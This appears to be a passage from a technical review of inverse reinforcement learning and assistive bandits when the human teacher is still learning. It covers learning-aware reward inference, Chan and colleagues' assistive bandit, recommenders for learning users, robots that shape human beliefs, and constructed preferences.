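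Watching someone learn through soft improvement steps doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, although watching someone learn does remove it in Giles and Chan's test. The results differ because a soft improvement step assumes that the teacher knows exactly what their current policy is worth, whereas Giles and Chan's teachers have to find out by trying things.

Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a small grid, giving the system the teacher's exact policies from before and after its first improvement. The initial policy, which was random, scored −19.7, and the improved one scored 0.72. A policy optimised for the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible.

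When the method was given only 1,000 steps of behaviour from each policy, it first had to estimate the policies. It then searched for one reward function that could explain every improvement, with a separate shaping term for each. It still outperformed most of the simulated teachers, including some that didn't learn by soft improvement, but scored slightly below the Q-learning teachers (3.65 against 3.99).

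Jacq and colleagues also used simulated robots, scaling scores so that the teacher's first observed policy scored 0 and the last scored 1. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, they scored −0.99, worse than the teacher's first observed policy. The researchers suspect that the hopper fell so often in early training that the system inferred that the teacher wanted to fall.

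### Steps that don't always help

A golfer who changes their grip may play worse for a month. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object to assuming that people improve steadily, because they make mistakes. The paper's method assumes only that the teacher adjusts their policy along the gradient, the direction that increases expected reward fastest. The teacher can still get worse if a step is too large.

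In their model, the policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights ω. If ∇ψ describes how the features the teacher collects would change with θ, and η is the size of the step, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, \nabla\psi_t\, \omega$$

The system chooses the weights that bring the predicted steps as close as possible to the observed ones. This is a least-squares problem, which has an exact solution when the step sizes are known.

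For example, let θ be the log-odds that someone chooses a ready-made coffee over a ready-made tea, and suppose coffee is worth d more than tea. If they choose coffee with probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p)d, which is d/4 at even odds. If they go from choosing coffee 50% of the time to 62% in one step, θ has risen by about 0.5, so d must be about 2 if the step size is 1, but about 1 if the step size is 2. The speed of learning and the size of the reward are therefore confounded, as β and the reward were for a stationary teacher. Once someone always chooses coffee, their choices stop changing, and we can infer nothing more about d from them.

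On a grid with five regions of different value, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the weights from all four kinds of simulated teacher, including three that didn't follow the gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the teacher that followed the gradient and needed more steps for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also inferred a good reward function for the hopper, but the comparison was uneven because their method had to weigh only two features, distance moved and effort used, while the rival method had to learn a whole neural network.

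Both methods also need plenty of behaviour from each policy. A person whose policy changes a little after every attempt provides only one trajectory from each. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore group neighbouring trajectories into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle, which they call bundle behaviour cloning. A larger bundle contains more data, but the policies that produced it differ more from one another.

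Let B be the number of trajectories in a bundle, T the number of steps in each, and ε now the most that the policy can change between trajectories. Within a bundle, the policy can then drift by at most Δ = (B − 1)ε, and their bound on the squared error in the estimated policy is

$$\frac{4}{BT}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} \;+\; \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta \;+\; 2\Delta^2$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and δ sets how often the bound may fail. The first term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise. At the experiment's settings, B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the second term is about 56,000 times ε. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the teacher's action probabilities change by less than about 0.002 percentage points from one trajectory to the next.

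The method worked better than this suggests. On a 7-by-7 grid, a policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the simulated teacher's own policy. The system used 5,000 attempts, though the general shape of the reward function had begun to appear after 750. A person making one cup of coffee a day would still need about two years to make 750 attempts. Sivakumar and colleagues also assume that the system knows the teacher's step size, which would not be known for a real person.

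*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a newer method in the same family. The method updates its estimates with a constant step size so that they can follow a reward function that changes over time.

### When the teacher gives up on an option

A person who samples several drinks and gradually settles on one faces a multi-armed bandit problem. Someone who already knows the best drink never tries the others, so their choices can't show how much worse those are. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that the choices a teacher makes while still exploring can reveal this, even though the system sees only which option the teacher picks each time and not how much they enjoyed it.

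One of the simulated teachers uses successive elimination. It tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far behind the leader's. The teacher can't be sure of an average after only a few tries, so the allowed shortfall starts large and shrinks. In the basic version it is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the teacher has tried each remaining option. When the teacher drops an option, the shortfall must be close to this limit, so the system can use the limit as its estimate.

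Suppose someone with 1,000 drinks ahead of them gives up on cocoa after 60 cups and on tea after 240, and drinks only coffee after that. The formula estimates that cocoa is 0.96 behind coffee and tea is 0.48 behind. If we don't know how cautious the person is, we can replace the limit with an unknown multiple of it and still conclude that cocoa is twice as far behind as tea.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. No method can do much better, and averaging the teacher's actual rewards would be only slightly more accurate. But a teacher who learns efficiently rarely tries bad options, and so reveals little about them. The researchers confirmed this trade-off in simulations, including one based on data from battery experiments, where the teacher was an algorithm searching for the charging method that makes a battery last longest.

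The estimate works only if when the teacher gives up on an option depends on how bad it is. Someone who tries every drink for exactly a week and then settles on their favourite may choose very well, but they would follow the same schedule whether the other drinks were slightly worse or disgusting. Guo and colleagues also leave teachers who explore at random to future work, and they note that people are known to explore this way.

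Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider any "no-regret" teacher, meaning one whose average regret per round falls towards zero. A teacher who always takes coffee qualifies whether they like only coffee or like every drink equally. No reward learner can distinguish these two cases, so the no-regret assumption alone isn't enough to infer how much the teacher values the other options.

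A reward learner can still identify a good choice. If it assumes the teacher's latest action is the best one, its total loss is at most 1 more than the teacher's regret when rewards are between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues can infer more because they know the teacher's exploration rule.

### A test on people

Economists have used the no-regret idea to estimate, from advertisers' bids, how much a click is worth to them. They traditionally assumed that bidders had reached an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing their own bid. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) instead makes the weaker assumption that bidders learn well enough to have little regret. Its estimates couldn't be checked, because nobody knew what a click was really worth to those advertisers.

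In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check their estimates of players' values because they had assigned those values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played in groups of five, with one auction every second for 25 minutes. Each player earned a randomly drawn value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. Some players knew their value, and others had to work it out from their earnings.

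To estimate a player's value, the method tries every possible value and calculates the player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned with the best fixed bid. It then selects the value with the smallest regret. In one type of auction, the typical error was 23.4%, the same as for the equilibrium method. In the other type, it was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, but only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant.

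Players with low values kept bidding too much, apparently because they disliked losing, and the lowest-value group earned less than half of what it could have. All the methods therefore tended to overestimate low values. In the first type of auction, the regret method's typical error was around 40% for the lowest-value players and 13% for the highest. So people can keep making a systematic error while they learn, and a model that accounts only for learning won't correct it.

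Nisan and Noti got more accurate estimates by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret. Later work, including *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), builds on this by assuming only that people are more likely to act in ways that leave them with less regret.

This is the best evidence from people, because the experimenters knew the true rewards. But they discarded the first half of every session as a learning phase, so their results don't show that a system can learn more about people by watching their early attempts. The results do support a model that tolerates some remaining mistakes.

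### How harmful is it to ignore the learning?

Giles and Chan found that a reward learner learned almost nothing about the reward when it treated a learning teacher as stationary. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' result, in which the teachers were half-trained Lunar Lander pilots and a reward learner that assumed they were near-optimal made only moderate errors. Three differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

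The mismatch was larger in Giles and Chan's test. Their teachers started with no knowledge and acted at random, while the reward learner assumed the teachers already knew the value of every action. Hong and colleagues' reassuring finding was about small mismatches, and the error grew as the pilots became less like the assumed expert.

The experiments also covered different stages of learning. Each of Hong and colleagues' pilots had a fixed level of skill, so the reward learner correctly assumed that the teacher wasn't changing, though it assumed the wrong level of skill. Giles and Chan's reward learner combined trajectories from the first attempt onwards, so it had to fit a single reward function to both the early wandering and the later skilled behavior.

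Third, the two papers measure error differently. Suppose the two rewards on the ice are really worth 4 and 2, and the reward learner is certain that they are worth 4 and 1. Giles and Chan's measure, the probability of the true reward function, is then zero, which is worse than the prior. By the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, the error is 1 out of a possible 20, and a system that acted on this estimate might make no mistakes. Their reward learner also had only one number to infer.

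The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither study used the other's measure, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Giles and Chan's figures also don't show how badly a robot would have served the teacher.

A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that the harm can fade with enough data. They consider a Boltzmann-rational teacher whose estimates approach the true values fast enough. Their reward learner counts how often the teacher has chosen each option since the beginning and infers the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Its average error tends to zero, even though it treats the teacher as if they were stationary.

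For example, suppose coffee is worth 2 more than tea, and β = 1. The teacher chooses at random for 100 mornings and then, having learned what both drinks are worth, takes coffee 88% of the time. The reward learner estimates the difference at 1.68 after 1,000 mornings and 1.96 after 10,000. The estimate approaches 2 because the random mornings, though still counted, make up a shrinking share of the record.

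The theorem holds only if the teacher keeps learning until their estimates are correct. Giles and Chan point out that their simulated teachers may never reach correct estimates if they explore too little. If the person whose grinder jammed never tries coffee again, a reward learner that treats them as stationary will infer with more confidence each morning that they prefer tea.

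## How can a system help a teacher who is still finding out what they want?

The person whose grinder jammed on the first morning has made tea ever since. Because they never try coffee again, a system can't find out whether they would enjoy it if it only watches, but a system that can act could make them a cup to find out.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a system can help someone who is still learning what they want. Their example is a robot that helps a person organise a desk. The person is still trying out arrangements, and the robot can show them one that would improve their posture but they would never have tried on their own.

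### A bandit for two players

Each round of the assistive bandit has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards that followed.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and gets the reward. The robot doesn't see the reward.

If the robot only watches the person pull the arms, the task becomes the inverse bandit, in which the robot has to work out the rewards from the person's choices. Guo and colleagues trace this problem back to Russell, who asked in a 1998 paper whether we can determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

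A robot can always match the person's own performance by pulling whichever arm they suggest, and it can do better if the person explores too little or chooses carelessly. But it learns about the rewards only through the suggestions, so the pair can't outperform an ideal player who sees every reward.

### Following someone who knows what they want

Suppose first that the person already knows how much they like each drink and only slips now and then. The robot counts their suggestions and serves the drink they have suggested most often. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the person suggests drink i, let $\mu_i$ be its average reward, and let a star mark the best drink. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total regret is at most

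$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{p_*} - \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2}$$

If coffee is worth 1 more than tea and the person suggests coffee 73% of the time, this comes to 8.9. The robot should therefore serve the wrong drink fewer than nine times on average, no matter how long it works.

No strategy can achieve this in an ordinary bandit, where the player has to find out the rewards by trial. On some problems, the player's total regret will keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The robot avoids this growth because the person has already done the exploring.

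### When copying locks in a mistake

The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose drink A always gives a reward of 0.5. Drink B is new to the person and gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The person first suggests B out of curiosity, then suggests whichever drink has the better average so far. The robot serves the drink with the most suggestions and breaks ties in favour of the most recently suggested drink.

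The first cup of B is bad and gives 0. The person then suggests A, so A and B have one suggestion each, and the robot serves A. The person learns nothing new about B from this, so they suggest A again, and A now has more suggestions than B. From then on, the person keeps suggesting A and the robot keeps serving it, so the pair loses an average of 0.2 per round forever. The first cup of B is bad 30% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.06 per round however long they continue.

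Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a robot that copies the person's most common suggestion is paired with a greedy person, who always suggests the arm with the best average reward. This pair is not consistent by their definition, which requires average regret per round to fall to zero.

A strictly greedy person would also get stuck without the robot, so in this example the robot only fails to help. But it would harm someone who still experimented. Suppose the person suggests B at random in one round out of twenty. Without the robot, they would keep trying B and eventually discover that it is better. But they have suggested A so much more often that the robot overrules every experiment, and they never taste B again.

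Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee for copying a no-regret teacher's latest action to tasks with several states, where the extra loss is at most 1 per state. The guarantee depends on the teacher's exploration. Copying is safer for a system that only predicts, as theirs does, because it doesn't change what the teacher experiences and so can't cut that exploration short.

The assistive robot can avoid the trap by exploring for the person. In Chan and colleagues' solution, it pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. For example, it could alternate between A and B in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which would take up only ten of the first thousand rounds. If the next two trials of B succeed, its average rises to 0.67 and the person starts to suggest it.

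Chan and colleagues prove that this pair is consistent as long as the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other. The person can be noisy and needn't explore. However, the result only concerns the long run. If the person suggests A a hundred times before changing their mind, the robot will keep serving A for about another hundred rounds.

### A poor strategy that makes a good partner

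Chan and colleagues show that a person who learns well isn't always easier to help. Their example is an old strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift". Each reward is either 1 or 0. After a 1 the person suggests the same arm again, and after a 0 they switch to another arm at random.

This is a poor way to play alone because the person never settles on one arm. With two arms that pay out 70% and 50% of the time, they choose the better arm in only 62.5% of rounds and earn an average of 0.075 less per round than if they always chose it, no matter how long they have played.

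If the robot knows the person's strategy, the pair can do as well as the best possible bandit player. Suppose the robot has just served coffee. If the person suggests coffee again, they enjoyed it, and if they suggest tea, they didn't. The robot can therefore treat each suggestion as a report on the last drink instead of a request for the next one. This lets it work out every reward exactly and feed the rewards into any bandit algorithm.

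A more sensible person would reveal less to the robot. Someone who has enjoyed ninety out of a hundred cups of coffee will suggest coffee again after a bad cup, so the robot doesn't learn that the cup was bad.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a pair can do if the suggestions carry too little information. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best one, j\*. Let $h_1, \dots, h_t$ be the suggestions up to round t, and let f(t) be a limit on the probability that the robot pulls a worse arm in that round. Then

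$$I(j^*;\, h_1, \dots, h_t) \;\ge\; (1 - f(t))\,\log_2 N \;-\; 1$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information, in bits, between the best arm and the suggestions. A robot that is nearly always right must have received almost as much information as it takes to name the best arm. With 16 drinks, naming one takes 4 bits, so a robot that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 2.6 bits from the suggestions.

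The proof counts the uncertainty that can remain. A robot that has heard the suggestions may be unsure whether its choice is right, which is at most 1 bit. If its choice is wrong, which happens with probability at most f(t), there is also the question of which other arm is best, and this is less than log₂ N bits. Subtracting both from the initial log₂ N gives the bound. (For two arms the bound is never above zero, so it places no limit on the pair.)

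The person's suggestions must carry at least that much information about what they have experienced. A person who has tried only tea can't tell the robot anything about coffee, however clearly they communicate, so the robot also has to make sure they try the other options.

### How much the model of learning matters

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people in a four-armed bandit task with 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The simulated people used five learning strategies. The researchers compared a robot that knew the person's strategy with one that assumed the person already knew the best arm and chose it except for occasional random picks.

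In the first test, the robot watched five choices without helping and estimated the four probabilities. Its score is the logarithm of the density that its belief assigned to the true probabilities. A robot that ignored the choices and kept its prior would score 0, so a negative score means the robot did worse than if it had not watched. In the second test, the robot helped, and the score is the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with the person playing alone.

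| How the person learns | Estimate, right model | Estimate, near-optimal model | Help, right model | Help, near-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: best average so far, but random 10% of the time | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
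| Upper credible limit: adds a bonus for uncertain arms, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: the optimal strategy when future rewards are discounted | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person was near-optimal, its estimate ended up worse than its prior for three of the five strategies. Help based on that assumption reduced the reward for every strategy except the upper credible limit.

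Help based on the right model increased the reward for every player except the Gittins player, who had almost nothing to gain and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute that small loss to the robot's training, which found good but not perfect policies. With help, the win-stay, lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player, as the theory predicts.

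A robot can also make the wrong assumption about how a person learns. The ε-greedy person benefited only from a robot with exactly the right model of their learning. A robot trained to help the Gittins player reduced the reward of three of the other four, but a robot trained on the ε-greedy person helped everyone else except the Gittins player. This suggests that some models of learning are safer guesses than others, although five artificial strategies are too few to show which would be safe with people.

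As the bound implies, strategies whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm also tended to give the pair lower regret (a correlation of −0.82 across 12 strategies). People who chose less randomly were easier to help.

In another version of the game, the robot had to decide each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. The trained robot started by trying all the arms so that the person could find out what they liked. It then watched the person choose for a while and spent the last rounds pulling the arm they seemed to prefer. A robot trained to help a near-optimal person skipped the first stage, since such a person has nothing to find out. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful here because the robot could learn from the person's choice only by letting them act on it.

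### Partners with biases, and real people

A person can have a lasting bias as well as incomplete knowledge. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who learns by trial but distorts rewards and probabilities as prospect theory describes. Unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, the robot in this study can tell which kind of outcome occurred, though not how much the person values it. It looks for values that explain the person's past choices, corrects them for the known bias, and picks the arm that then looks best.

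When the riskier of two arms was better, the average return over 300 rounds was 82.0 for the person alone and 84.1 with the robot's help, still far below the 100.4 of an unbiased player. The improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the robot slightly reduced the return, from 161.4 to 159.2, because the person's caution happened to suit the problem. The robot knew the exact strength of the bias in both cases, so these results don't suggest that correcting a learning person's bias is easy.

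Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired real people with several bandit-playing agents. Some teams did better than either the person or the agent alone. As in the simulations, an agent that played better alone didn't always make a better team. People who worked with an agent slightly better than themselves could improve a great deal, but an agent only as good as they were could make them much worse. The results also suggested that people explore in different ways and may do better with an agent whose strategy matches their own. A robot that uses one model of learning for everybody would not account for these differences.

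Since so much depends on the model, one option is to do without it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training an assistant to increase how much a person's actions influence what happens next, so that the person can reach a wide range of outcomes. In the kitchen, such an assistant might repair the grinder and restock both tea and coffee. Neither the assistant nor the person needs to know which drink the person prefers. But this goal doesn't help the assistant decide which drink to serve when it has to choose, and the person may still never try coffee, even with a working grinder.

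### Recommending to a user who is still learning

A bandit treats every arm separately, so the person learns nothing about tea from drinking coffee. A website that recommends films or recipes has far too many items to learn about individually, so users judge a new item by its resemblance to others they have tried. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) modelled such a user in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*.

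In each round, the system shows the user two items. The user picks one, consumes it and finds out how much they enjoyed it, while the system sees only the choice. Each item has a list of d features, a, and the user's average enjoyment of the item is a weighted sum of these features. The user doesn't know the true weights θ\* and relies on a current estimate θ_t. They may also favour unfamiliar items out of curiosity or avoid them out of caution.

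Yao and colleagues don't specify how the user learns. They assume only that the user's estimates improve for the kinds of item they have tried. With high probability, the error in the user's estimate for item a is at most

$$c\,t^{\gamma}\,\sqrt{a^{\top} V_t^{-1} a}$$

apart from a factor that depends on how high that probability must be. V_t is a matrix that adds up everything the user has consumed, and the square root shrinks as they try more items like a. The constants c and γ describe how badly the user learns (this γ isn't a discount factor). For example, let c = 1 and γ = 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the error is at most about 0.05 for a kind of item that the user has tried 2,500 times, and 0.5 for an unrelated kind that they have tried 25 times.

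A system that treats these errors as random noise can reinforce them. Suppose its early recommendations include little spicy food. The user still has a poor idea of how much they like spice, so they turn down a curry they would have loved. The system infers that they dislike curry and recommends it less often, so the user has fewer chances to find out otherwise.

Yao and colleagues' method tracks which sets of weights are still possible, using a region shaped like a stretched ball. If the user knew their own taste perfectly, each choice between two items would cut the region with a plane and show which side the true weights were on. With five features, 320 well-chosen comparisons would then guarantee an error below 0.01, for true weights of length 1.

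When the user is still learning, the system calculates a margin of error for each answer from what the user has consumed. If the margin is small enough, the system makes a shallower cut that allows for it. Otherwise it sets the answer aside and prepares the user. It finds the most and least familiar combinations of features, then offers two items that match on the familiar combination but lie at opposite extremes of the unfamiliar one. For example, it might offer very hot and very mild versions of a favourite noodle dish. Whichever the user picks, they learn something about how much they care about heat. After a set number of rounds, the system stops preparing the user and recommends its best guess.

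Over T rounds, the total regret grows at most in proportion to $d^2\,T^{1/2+\gamma}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the user applies good statistical methods, γ is close to 0 and the bound grows roughly as the square root of T. As γ approaches 1/2, where the user's estimates may never become accurate, the bound approaches linear growth in T and guarantees little. Over 10,000 rounds, raising γ from 0 to 0.2 increases the factor $T^{1/2+\gamma}$ from 100 to 631.

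In simulations, this method had lower regret than three standard algorithms for learning from comparisons. Two of these performed poorly because they rely on errors being random. The third did reasonably well with users who started out well informed, but much worse with users who knew little about some features, because it could not prepare them.

The guarantee relies on the user always consuming one of the two items, and on the catalogue having something close to almost any combination of features. A real user who dislikes both versions of the noodles can close the app instead.

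### Do shrinking errors make the problem easier?

Yao and colleagues left open whether another method could do better for a given γ. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, as part of a broader study of whether answers that become more accurate with experience are easier to learn from than answers with arbitrary errors.

In their model, a system again shows two options, a and a′, in each round. If μ is the true value of an option, and σ turns a difference in value into a probability, the person chooses a with probability

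$$\sigma\big(\mu(a) - \mu(a') + c_t\big), \qquad |c_t| \le C\,t^{\rho - 1}$$

The error c_t can depend on the options and on everything that has happened so far, but the upper limit on its size shrinks over time. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly this limit shrinks. With ρ = 0.75, the limit after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of its initial value.

Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case every system has a regret of at least the order of

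$$d\,\max\left(\sqrt{T},\; T^{\rho}\right)$$

even if it knows ρ. Earlier researchers had proved bounds of the same order for errors that don't have to shrink. Cheng and colleagues take this as a hint that the shrinkage may not help. They don't claim more, because the earlier bounds apply to somewhat different problems, such as choosing among a fixed number of options.

The result is less surprising given that the earlier bounds depend on the total size of the errors. An error that shrinks this slowly has a total comparable to that of a small constant error. With ρ = 0.75 and C = 1, the shrinking limits add up to about 1,300 over 10,000 rounds, while a constant limit of 0.1, their final value, would add up to 1,000.

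The proof shows how small errors can hide a preference. Suppose a person's ideal amount of sugar is a small amount β above or below the usual amount. A cup that differs from the usual amount by x is worth βx − x²/2 to someone who wants more sugar and −βx − x²/2 to someone who wants less. An error of size βx can cancel the first term, so that both kinds of person give the same ratings. If every available cup is within β of the usual amount, this error is never larger than β². The system then can't tell which way to adjust the sugar. If it serves the usual amount, it loses β²/2 per cup, so the loss is about as large as the error, both per cup and in total. Cheng and colleagues prove this first for ratings and then for comparisons.

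This argument assumes that errors fall exactly where they hide what the person wants. When someone is learning to like coffee, their errors come from the cups they happened to drink and aren't arranged to mislead the system. The bound therefore shows that shrinking errors alone can't guarantee faster learning, but typical learning teachers may still be easier to learn from than the worst case.

Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors, when the true value of the options curves smoothly down from a single peak. The algorithm repeatedly compares its current option with a nearby one and moves towards the one the person picks, taking smaller steps if ρ is large. A system that doesn't know ρ faces a trade-off, because small steps protect it from persistent errors but waste time if the person was accurate from the start.

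The same lower bound holds when enjoyment is a weighted sum of features, as in Yao and colleagues' model. So the rate at which their regret grows with the number of rounds, $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

The two models differ in why people improve. Cheng and colleagues assume that errors shrink over time, whatever the system shows. In Yao and colleagues' model, users improve only on the kinds of item they try. This better describes the person with the jammed grinder, whose opinion of coffee won't become more accurate after another year of drinking tea.

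### What does the person believe now?

A system has to know what a person currently thinks before it can correct a mistaken opinion. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to infer how much better one arm seems to the person than another, rather than how much better it is. They argue that these beliefs drive the actions of a person who is still learning, and that an observer without further information can learn nothing else about the rewards from those actions.

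Their method assumes that the person picks arms at random, favouring those that seem good and those they are unsure about. Let $m_a$ be the person's estimate for arm a and $s_a$ their uncertainty. The probability of choosing it is

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{m_a - \kappa}{s_a}\right)$$

where v is a known S-shaped curve and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate the uncertainties from how often the person has tried each arm, given their initial uncertainty and how much the rewards vary. Running the curve backwards then gives the perceived gap between two arms:

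$$m_1 - m_2 = s_1\, v^{-1}(q_1) - s_2\, v^{-1}(q_2)$$

Suppose v is the cumulative normal curve and both uncertainties are 1. A person who chooses coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% thinks coffee is better by 1.05. If the true figure is 71%, the gap is 1.11, so a small mistake in the probabilities does little harm. But the gap grows from 4.65 at 99% to 6.18 at 99.9%, so Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which the person is still exploring.

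Estimating the probabilities is harder, because a single choice reveals very little about them. In one set of simulations, the choosers kept their probabilities fixed for 500 to 2,000 choices at a time so that the observer could count how often they picked each arm. An algorithm can postpone its learning like this, but a person is unlikely to make 500 choices without changing their mind. Petriconi and colleagues suggest that future methods could use the fact that beliefs change gradually from one choice to the next.

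### Robots that steer how people learn

The robots described so far influence what people learn by choosing what those people experience. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) makes this influence part of the robot's plan. Someone who steers a robot arm for the first time may underestimate its inertia, and will gradually correct this by watching how the arm moves. If the robot can predict how each movement will change the person's understanding, it can choose movements that teach them faster.

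Tian and colleagues represent a person's beliefs, such as how the arm responds to commands, as a set of numbers θ. A neural network predicts the next θ from the person's initial beliefs and everything that has happened since. Nobody can observe θ directly, so they train the network on recordings of people learning a task. They assume that at each moment the person acts optimally, with some random error, given their current beliefs, and they find the network and initial beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable.

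This would normally require solving a new planning problem every time the beliefs changed. Tian and colleagues avoid that by approximating the robot's motion with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic function. A formula then gives the best action.

The robot then plans as if the person's beliefs were part of its environment. In the teaching experiments, its reward in each step was

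$$-\,\lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where θ\* is the truth about the robot, u_H is the person's command, and u is the command that the robot carries out, an equal mixture of the person's and its own. The first term rewards the robot for correcting the person's beliefs, and the second penalises it for interfering.

Simulated people who learned by small corrections came to understand the robot much faster with this teaching than on their own, and the robot stopped interfering once they understood it. In one case the robot never stopped pushing, because the simulated person steering the arm ignored small discrepancies and their beliefs stayed slightly wrong.

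In other simulations, the person knew how the robot worked but was mistaken about which tray had room for an object, or about the best way to reach for a cup. The robot only had to complete the task with little interference. It pushed hard at the beginning, until the person adopted its goal or route, and helped less afterwards. A robot that didn't know people could change their minds pushed too weakly to persuade them and eventually gave in. Tian and colleagues built these robots to know the right answer in advance. If such a robot were wrong, it would persuade the person to make the same mistake. Even a robot that is right may be changing what the person wants instead of informing them.

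The researchers also tested teaching on people, who steered a real robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. Twelve people practised without help to provide the training data. Ten others then guided the arm around four points on a table. The arm drifted to one side, and each person used two versions with different drifts, one that taught them about the drift and one that left them to work it out.

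The teaching robot began by exaggerating its drift, so that people noticed it sooner. Their commands were closer to optimal with the teaching robot than without it (p = 0.001). Yet they didn't feel they had performed better (p = 0.69) or understood the robot better (p = 0.30). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference, since each run lasted about a minute.

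People's commands improved, which is good evidence that a robot can affect how they learn, because the researchers measured the commands themselves and not the arm's movement. But the robot mixed in its own commands throughout, so the test doesn't show how well people would have steered alone afterwards. The model also described an average person, although people may learn in different ways.

Another risk, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person may have a bias the model leaves out. The network will then adjust its estimate of the person's beliefs to account for that bias. For example, someone who starts every turn too late because they don't plan ahead may look like someone who underestimates the arm's inertia. The robot would exaggerate its inertia to correct a belief the person never held.

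## Is the teacher learning, or are the teacher's preferences changing?

Models of a learning teacher assume that the teacher has fixed preferences and discovers them through experience. For example, they assume a fixed number for how much a person would enjoy coffee, and every cup brings the person's estimate closer to that number. Many psychologists doubt that people have such numbers for most of the things they choose between.

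### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked for them. The article opens with a joke about three baseball umpires: the first calls pitches as they look, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until someone calls them. A learning teacher resembles the first umpire, because each option has a fixed value that the teacher may misjudge. A Boltzmann-rational teacher resembles the second, because this teacher knows what every option is worth. Slovic argues that the evidence best fits the third, because people often construct a preference when asked for one.

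Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino. The safer of two bets had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 88% asked more for the riskier one, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

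No single reward function fits both sets of answers. This is a problem for systems that combine several kinds of evidence, as Jeon and colleagues propose, because such systems assume that all the evidence is about the same reward.

The reversals probably happen because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money and away from the odds. When the prizes were non-cash items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A reward learner could therefore treat prices as biased and choices as correct, but Slovic warns that calling the riskier bet "overpriced" doesn't make the choice the true preference. Deciding which answer counts requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

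*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explicitly assumes that people have true preferences, which biases can hide. This is reasonable for the problems in its tests, which have correct answers, but a choice between two bets with the same average payoff has no correct answer.

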